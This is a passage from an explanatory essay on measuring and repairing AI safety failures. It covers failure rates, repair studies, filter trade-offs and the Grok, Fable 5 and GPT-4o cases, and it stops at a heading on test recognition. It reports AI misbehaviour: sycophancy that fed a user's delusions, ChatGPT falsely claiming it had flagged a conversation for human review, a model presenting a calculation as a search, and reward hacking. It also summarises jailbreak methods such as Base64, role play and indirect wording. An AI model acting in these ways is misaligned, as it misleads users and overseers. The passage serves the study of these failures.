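| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
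| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

About one in 27,000 GPT-5.4 responses falls into the self-harm category. At a billion responses a day, that would be about 37,000. The grader records only whether a response falls into the category, not whether it could have hurt someone.

Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, and three were lower. Perfect debugging would instead have produced a steady decline as use accumulated. The increases don't show that OpenAI's repairs failed, because each release was a new model and people's requests changed between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates also typically changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

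The forecasts were useful but uneven. Among the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of change correctly for 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Across all 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

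These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who expect to be refused or reported may well prefer a temporary chat. The rates also count only what the grader recognised.

The upper limits on frequency are higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, but they assumed that their audit would notice one only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those that occur in more than about 29 responses per million. This limit is nearly seven times the one the rule of three gives for a known failure that never appears in the same sample.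 At a billion responses a day, an unknown kind of misbehaviour could occur more than 28,000 times daily without exceeding the limit. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### What an estimate gives the debugger

To patch a failure by training, a developer normally needs an example of it. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, show that a failure's probability can be estimated without one. One of their methods runs the model on $n$ inputs, records the scores it gives to every possible next word-piece, and splits each set of scores into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the unwanted word-piece. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can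 register a probability of one in a million even if none of the thousand inputs caused the failure. This works only if the two parts vary roughly independently. According to Pernice and Aranguri, importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, which covered only single word-pieces. A developer who has only this kind of estimate still lacks an example to train against.

Other estimates help with the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find more dangerous questions for the same money. The choice was correct 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The unsafe copies that Angell and colleagues made write out harmful answers that the original would give only rarely, and the estimates identify the wordings most likely to produce them. A developer can use these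 answers and wordings to make patches, but only for requests already on the list.

Developers can act on an estimated failure rate before anyone finds an example of the failure. If the forecast rate is too high for the planned number of users, they can delay the release or limit access while they keep searching for examples.

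## Whether a fix carries over to cases it was not made from

A developer who trains a model to stop giving one harmful answer also wants it to stop giving similar answers to requests nobody has tested. The calculation for perfect debugging assumed that every fix was complete and had no side effects. A real fix can be too narrow and miss other versions of the same failure. It can also be so broad that the model refuses harmless requests, or make the model worse at something unrelated.

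### How training on one request changes other answers

One common method of repair uses pairs of answers. Take a request $x$ to which the model gave a harmful answer $y_l$. The developer supplies a better answer $y_w$, such as a refusal, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

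Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer before the repair, and $\pi$ is its probability during the repair. $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the harmful one, compared with their probabilities before the repair.

The formula involves only the request $x$, but answers to other requests change too because they depend on the same weights. Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing $x$, and let $\nabla f(x)$ list how much $f(x)$ would rise for a small increase in each weight. A small training step towards refusing $x$ moves the weights by $\eta\nabla f(x)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. For another request $x'$, the leaning towards refusal then changes by approximately

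$$\eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

If the same weights push both requests towards refusal, this number is large and the fix carries over. The developer wants this if $x'$ is harmful, but not if it is harmless. If the number is close to zero, the model answers $x'$ as it did before. A negative number means that training the model to refuse $x$ makes it more likely to answer $x'$. The developer chooses $x$ but does not choose how the weights link it to other requests.

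### The role-play fix of 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is an influential account of why safety training can be too narrow. It tests 28 jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' red-teaming.

They called one cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement, which a refusal rarely follows in ordinary text. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when they changed the opening to "Hello!"

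The other cause was mismatched generalisation, which happens when a model learns a much wider range of skills from its initial training text than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests written in this code. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it had a skill that its safety training did not cover.

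Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and this worked well within role play. One popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. But the fix was too broad, because Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside a role-play jailbreak. It was also too narrow, because combinations of other techniques succeeded on up to 84% of the requests, and at least one of the 28 jailbreaks worked for each of the 32 requests.

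Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem. Their models are now very old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer training. That training can hold against individual attack techniques but fail when attackers combine them. Other recent experiments give more support to repair.

### Automated repair, tested on unseen cases

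In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a training program, train the model for about half an hour, and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The agents never saw the questions.

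The researchers scored each fix by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. They combined the scores from the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a fix scored zero if there was even one benchmark it did not improve. The best fixes closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. All ten failures became less common, but several remained far from solved.

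Chen and colleagues then tested the fixes on unseen cases. For each failure, they had hidden from the agents one benchmark with new subject matter, new scenarios or a different format. One failure was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that somebody has planted in material it is processing. Unlike the other benchmarks, its hidden benchmark tested a model using software tools. The top-scoring fix for each failure beat the unrepaired model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases.

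The next test was an automated audit called Petri, in which another model invented new situations and talked to the repaired model for one, three or five turns. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers also applied the same training methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. This last result is useful to developers because it shows that the methods work on other models, but it doesn't test whether a single repair covers new requests.

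How well a fix carried over depended heavily on the variety of benchmarks used to make it. When the agents worked on prompt injection with just one benchmark, their best fix closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%. In a repeat of the experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each used a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on average the winning fixes made almost no difference on the tests they had not targeted. Developers who check a fix only against the kind of test it came from could easily mistake a narrow fix for a general one.

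In the same experiment, models could score higher on two of the jailbreak benchmarks by refusing more. The researchers rejected some fixes because they made models refuse too many harmless requests. On these two benchmarks, the rejected fixes closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while the accepted fixes closed 29% and 43%. A developer who looked only at the safety score would therefore have chosen the rejected fixes, even though one of them left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

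The accepted fixes lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The fixes still passed the researchers' check because, with so few test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also didn't test whether the fixes would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

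In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose its fixes, so this is weaker evidence about unseen cases than the work on small models.

Researchers already know how to measure all of these failures. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that an earlier automated agent also reduced known failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents under pressure to score well will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. That worry applies most to problems without a reliable test, and benchmarks reduce it only for what they measure.

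### A patch that leaves the weights alone

A developer can also train a small addition to a model and leave its weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 artificial word-pieces in front of every request. Each is a list of numbers adjusted by training, so it doesn't correspond to a real word. This patch contains 0.003% as many numbers as Llama-2-7B, the model it was made for, so a company can easily send it to customers between major releases.

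The researchers first trained the patch to imitate a safer model, then to prefer the safer model's answers to the original's. They did this separately for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. To test the toxicity patch, they held back a tenth of the prompts and sampled 25 answers to each. The patch reduced toxicity substantially, while the instruction "Generate safe responses" made little difference. The patch also worked on prompts from a second dataset, which is better evidence that it carries over.

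The method requires an existing safer model to imitate. It can copy that model's good behaviour, but Arif and colleagues give no reason to expect it to repair failures that the safer model shares.

### Small errors in training with wide effects

The effects of training can carry over much further than intended. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes experiments on why it happens. In one, researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

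The researchers looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after this kind of training. One was most active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this pattern to the activity of an ordinary model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from a badly behaved model reduced them. The pattern apparently represents a general type of character. If so, training on bad car advice strengthens that character, which also affects answers about money.

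Good behaviour also carried over. The researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, it gave no misaligned answers to their open-ended test questions.

This supports the hope that a fix can work well beyond the examples it was made from. But the 0% result covers only a limited set of questions, and the researchers were reversing a change they had just made. Failures that come from the original training may be harder to reverse. The result also means developers need to check the examples in a patch carefully, since wrong answers on one subject could make the model's behaviour worse on many others.

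### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of a different kind of repair, activation steering. It works like the method Angell and colleagues used to make unsafe copies, except that the developer adds a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

The researchers collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a detailed harmful answer. For each harmful request, they created 19 versions with the same harmful purpose, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. They also created ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words.

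They then tested four steering methods on four of the models. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones it did not refuse:

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
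| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

AST adds the refusal pattern to every request, so it blocks many harmless ones. The other methods are designed to be more selective. AlphaSteer came close to a clean repair on Qwen 3B, where it more than doubled refusals of harmful requests and lost only 4.4 points on harmless ones. On Llama 8B, it lost 23.3 points on harmless requests, so a developer can't assume that a method will be as precise on one model as on another.

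A repaired model needs to be tested on both general ability and harmless neighbours, because damage can show up in one test and not the other. With CAST, Llama 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B answered nearly all the harmless neighbours but lost 10.3 points on MMLU.

These were small models, and Canesse and colleagues used another model to recognise refusals. That model agreed with human reviewers 92.6% of the time, so differences of a few points may not mean much. But its error rate is too low to explain why Gemma 4B answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours after the AST repair.

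### Stopping the crash without fixing the cause

With ordinary software, researchers can compare a repair with a known correct one. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the steering project despite its name, tested AI agents that repair security flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the program, a crash report, and an input that caused the crash. Many earlier benchmarks counted a repair as successful if the input that had caused the crash no longer did so.

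One flaw was in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which another component runs. When a function has many arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and the component running the instructions crashed when it looked for the list. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, whereas an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred.

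The agent's repair stopped the reported crash but left the compiler producing bad instructions. Similar operations that read their arguments elsewhere could still crash. If the first argument was a list, the program passed the new check and silently used the wrong values, which could be harder to notice than a crash.

Shen and colleagues assembled 213 such tasks. They generated more inputs that set off the same flaw, and ran harmless inputs to check that the program still gave the right results. The top three agents stopped the reported crash in 97% to 98% of tasks. Between 76% and 82% of the repairs also stopped the crashes from the other inputs. Only 57% to 59% did all this and left the program's normal behaviour intact.

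The researchers chose flaws whose causes lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so these figures probably exaggerate how often agents miss the cause of a typical flaw. But the gap between 97% and 59% shows how little a developer learns by retrying only the input that caused the crash. Checking a repair is harder for developers of language models, because they have no correct set of weights to compare it with.

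### Grok's restrictions, one at a time

The chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed people before X restricted it, according to an estimate by the researcher Genevieve Oh in The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

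X's first restriction limited the feature to paying users. According to Latest Gadgets' *The Issues Around Grok & Explicit Images* (2026), critics said this simply made creating intimate images a premium service.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including those who paid. But the fix did not cover Grok's standalone app, Grok Imagine, according to Diciu in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*. Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to the app and asked for bikinis. The app produced short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters could post on X with no sign of moderation.

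X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where this is illegal. Storey points out in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that people might get round the block with a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another country. Ofcom welcomed X's changes but continued its investigation.

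In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to describe scenes indirectly instead of asking for them outright, which is close to what Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict. It also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

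The restrictions may still have prevented many images. WIRED counted images it found on a website, and that count can't be compared with an hourly rate of production. Some of the images could also have been made before the restrictions. But the findings show that X had not eliminated the problem five months after announcing the main fix. As with Waymo's school-bus recall, people outside the company showed what the fix had missed.

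### The new classifier for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality.

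Anthropic judged the breach minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Even so, it trained a new safety classifier to block the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. The classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

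A 99% block rate is a strong result for a repair made in less than three weeks, but it applies to the technique Anthropic trained the classifier to stop. Anthropic gave no comparable rate for techniques the classifier had not been trained on. It reported that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. It also said that making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

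The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic didn't say how many. Some of this is intentional, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only those requests and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic had already made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would frustrate some users.

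### What a filter's mistakes add up to

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests blocks 9,900 and misses 100. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, it blocks about ten million of them.

Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and $w$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. The chance that a blocked request is really harmful is

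$$\frac{hc}{hc+(1-h)w}.$$

With the numbers above, this comes to about one in 1,000. For half the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

A developer can adjust the balance by changing how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. To see what this costs, suppose the filter gives each request a score, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If one setting catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, the other settings follow:

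| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 370,000 |
| 99% | 100 | about 10 million |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 59 million |

Going from 99% to 99.9% stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks about 49 million more harmless ones. This could be worthwhile if each harmful request might lead to a serious cyberattack, but probably not if it might lead to a rude joke. A better classifier would separate the two curves further, stopping more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones.

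Developers can also limit the effect of each mistake. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so many users still get an answer, though from a less capable model. Another option is to apply the filter only to requests on a dangerous subject. If one request in 50 in the example concerned computer security, including all the harmful ones, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless security requests would block only about 200,000 harmless requests.

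In practice, the error rate would probably be higher among people whose job is to find and fix security flaws, because harmless security work looks a lot like an attack. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of all requests could block a quarter of theirs. Canesse and colleagues found this sort of damage around harmful requests in their neighbourhood tests.

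## Whether tests resemble the circumstances of use

Most safety figures, including the 99% block rate of Anthropic's new classifier, describe a system's behaviour only in the situations its developer chose to test. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between those situations and actual use.

Let $s_c$ be the share of conversations that take place in circumstances $c$, and $f_c$ the model's failure rate in those circumstances. The overall failure rate is

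$$R = \sum_c s_c f_c.$$

A distribution shift between testing and public use can change how often a model fails, because some kinds of conversation become more common. Suppose a model fails in one in 100,000 short conversations and in one in 100 very long ones. If one test conversation in 10,000 is very long, the developer will measure a failure rate of about one in 91,000. If one public conversation in 100 is very long, the real rate will be about one in 9,100, ten times as high, even though the model is the same.

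A developer can allow for a difference between the tests and use if its size is known. If no circumstance is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the tests. But if the tests omit a circumstance, they give no upper bound on how often the model fails in it.

### Why use keeps moving

In its first notice about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context". New users bring languages and customs that testers may not have covered. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested models in five Indic languages and reported that earlier studies of whether models act differently when tested had used only English.

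Companies also keep adding tools and features. ChatGPT can remember details from a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A model's behaviour can also depend on how a request reaches it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handles harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the standing instructions include safety guidance, than when other companies' software uses the model without such instructions.

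People also change their behaviour because the product exists. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Testers could not have sampled those conversations before people began having them. OpenAI later replayed recent conversations with a new model, which keeps its tests closer to current use, but the tests will still miss whatever people start doing after the release.

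### Ten features of a conversation

Conversations differ in the user's age, language and state of mind, and in their subject, tone, length, standing instructions, available tools, attached files and the contents of the model's memory. If each of these ten features can take ten values, there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations. A million tests can cover at most one in 10,000 of them.

This calculation makes testing look less effective than it is, since most failures probably don't depend on all ten features. Suppose a failure needs particular values of three features, and testers choose all values at random. One test in 1,000 will have the right three values, so a million tests will include about 1,000 that do. If the failure needs six particular values, a million tests have a 63% chance of including at least one test with all six. If it needs eight, the chance is about 1%.

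Developers can expect to find failures that occur only when two or three features coincide, provided they thought to vary those features in their tests, but they may never have thought of the one that matters. Ten years ago, for example, few people would have thought to test whether software behaves differently with a user who believes it is a god.

### Long conversations

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies has about a 0.1% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 1,000 replies has a 9.5% chance.

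In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes let content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

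The best-documented long conversation is between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks believed ChatGPT's claims for about three weeks before he stopped, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

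Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran some of them through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published that March to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in practice when it released them. Adler told Nolan that the signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

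The case also shows how a report of harm can fail to reach anyone who could act on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler describes how Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that the conversation was marked for human review, but it could not request a review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

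One conversation can't establish that length caused the failure. A user who keeps going for 300 hours is unusual in other ways, and the model may have been too agreeable from the start. Experiments that vary only the length are better evidence. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran one in *LongGuard* on 15 safety filters, counting strict and loose settings separately. They hid a harmful passage in harmless text from Wikipedia and increased the total length of the input. On average, the filters recognised 76% of the harmful inputs at about 250 words but only 25% at about 32,000 words.

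The filters varied widely:

| Filter | Harmful inputs recognised at about 250 words | At about 4,000 words | At about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard was the third-best filter on this list for short inputs and the worst for long ones. A developer who compared filters only on short inputs could easily choose one that performs poorly on long inputs.

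To find out why performance fell, the researchers repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole input. Recognition then fell much less, from 85% to 67.5%. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from dilution, since the harmful passage had made up a smaller share of what the filter read. A long conversation about somebody's despair has warning signs throughout, so it is more like the repeated passage than like one harmful paragraph in an encyclopedia. The larger loss seems more relevant when someone gives a brief sign of danger during weeks of talk about other things.

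One remedy is to split a long text into pieces and check each one. With suitable settings, this improved the average for six filters by 22% across five benchmarks. But each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 72% of harmless conversations of 128 pieces.

Results for chatbots are more mixed. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that adding earlier turns to a conversation mostly had neutral or beneficial effects on three models' answers, though one model became less accurate and overconfident when those turns were misleading. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful aim, and the model's answers sometimes became less safe even though the pressure on it did not increase.

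OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. It later reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) that a further update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

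### Users in crisis

The same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. In an example from OpenAI, a user enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that, after two nights without sleep, they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A curious, playful reply is fine if the user is a novelist trying out a character, but it could encourage a manic user to get into a car. Anyone judging the reply needs to know which user sent the message, and the message alone may not reveal that.

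Such users are a small share of all users, but there are many of them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* mentions 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The estimates cover people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

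An ordinary sample of conversations would include few users who show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain such signs. By the rule of three, a developer needs 300 responses to these messages without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1% for them. A random sample would need about 600,000 messages to include 300 of them, and graders would still have to recognise them.

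OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult cases. In more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of GPT-5's responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% after an update. In conversations about other mental health problems, the share rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimated that failures in real use had fallen by 65% in both areas. If these estimates are right, the update greatly reduced a serious failure. But the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so it is somewhat uncertain which responses count as failures.

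Tests that include users in distress may still miss failures that appear when the distress involves a delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) compared pairs of simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user whose distress grew over 16 turns. In one version the user was only distressed, and in the other the same distress was bound up with a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose. The chatbots recognised distress about as often in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the deluded user to help.

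The newest commercial models in the experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. This is good evidence that developers can make the failure much rarer. But another model played the users, and the researchers switched off the chatbots' reasoning. They also took only the most likely answer each time, which can hide rare failures.

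Aquilina and colleagues also instructed the models to assess the user's distress before replying. This made the models safer with users who were only distressed, but not with those who were also deluded. Instructing the models to assess whether the user was deluded worked better when combined with guidance on how to respond, though the most vulnerable models did not recognise delusions reliably. A developer who tested the first instruction only with users who were distressed but not deluded would have thought it worked.

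The two sides in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death disagree about both the context and the effect of ChatGPT's answers. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that the chatbot "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". OpenAI said publicly that the lawsuit quoted selected portions of the conversations that needed more context. The company also said it had given the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either account against them.

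### What the GPT-4o trials measured

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update in April 2025 by giving it to real users, so the test questions came from real use. The trial still did not detect the sycophancy, because it did not measure the effects that mattered.

OpenAI says that in such trials it measures users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers, and how they use the product. The update's new reward signal also came from the thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on a measure it had used to train it. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, OpenAI could not have detected the problem from users' approval in the trial.

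The timing of the feedback made this worse. In its first notice, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy an answer that validates their anger and regret acting on it a week later. Averages would also have hidden rare harm. If an update pleased most users but encouraged a dangerous impulse in one in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people would include about one such person, and that person might well give the answer a thumbs-up.

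The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch this. Somebody who asks for advice about a quarrel and is encouraged to act rashly isn't malicious. Researchers at OpenAI were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the checks before release did not yet include this work.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the ratings looked good, and to consider an extra trial in which volunteers would give it direct feedback. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. These tests should catch later versions of failures OpenAI now knows about, but they came too late for Brooks, whose experience Adler dates to May. OpenAI had already restored the older GPT-4o by then, so the rollback evidently had not ended ChatGPT's tendency to agree too much.

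### Models that recognise a test

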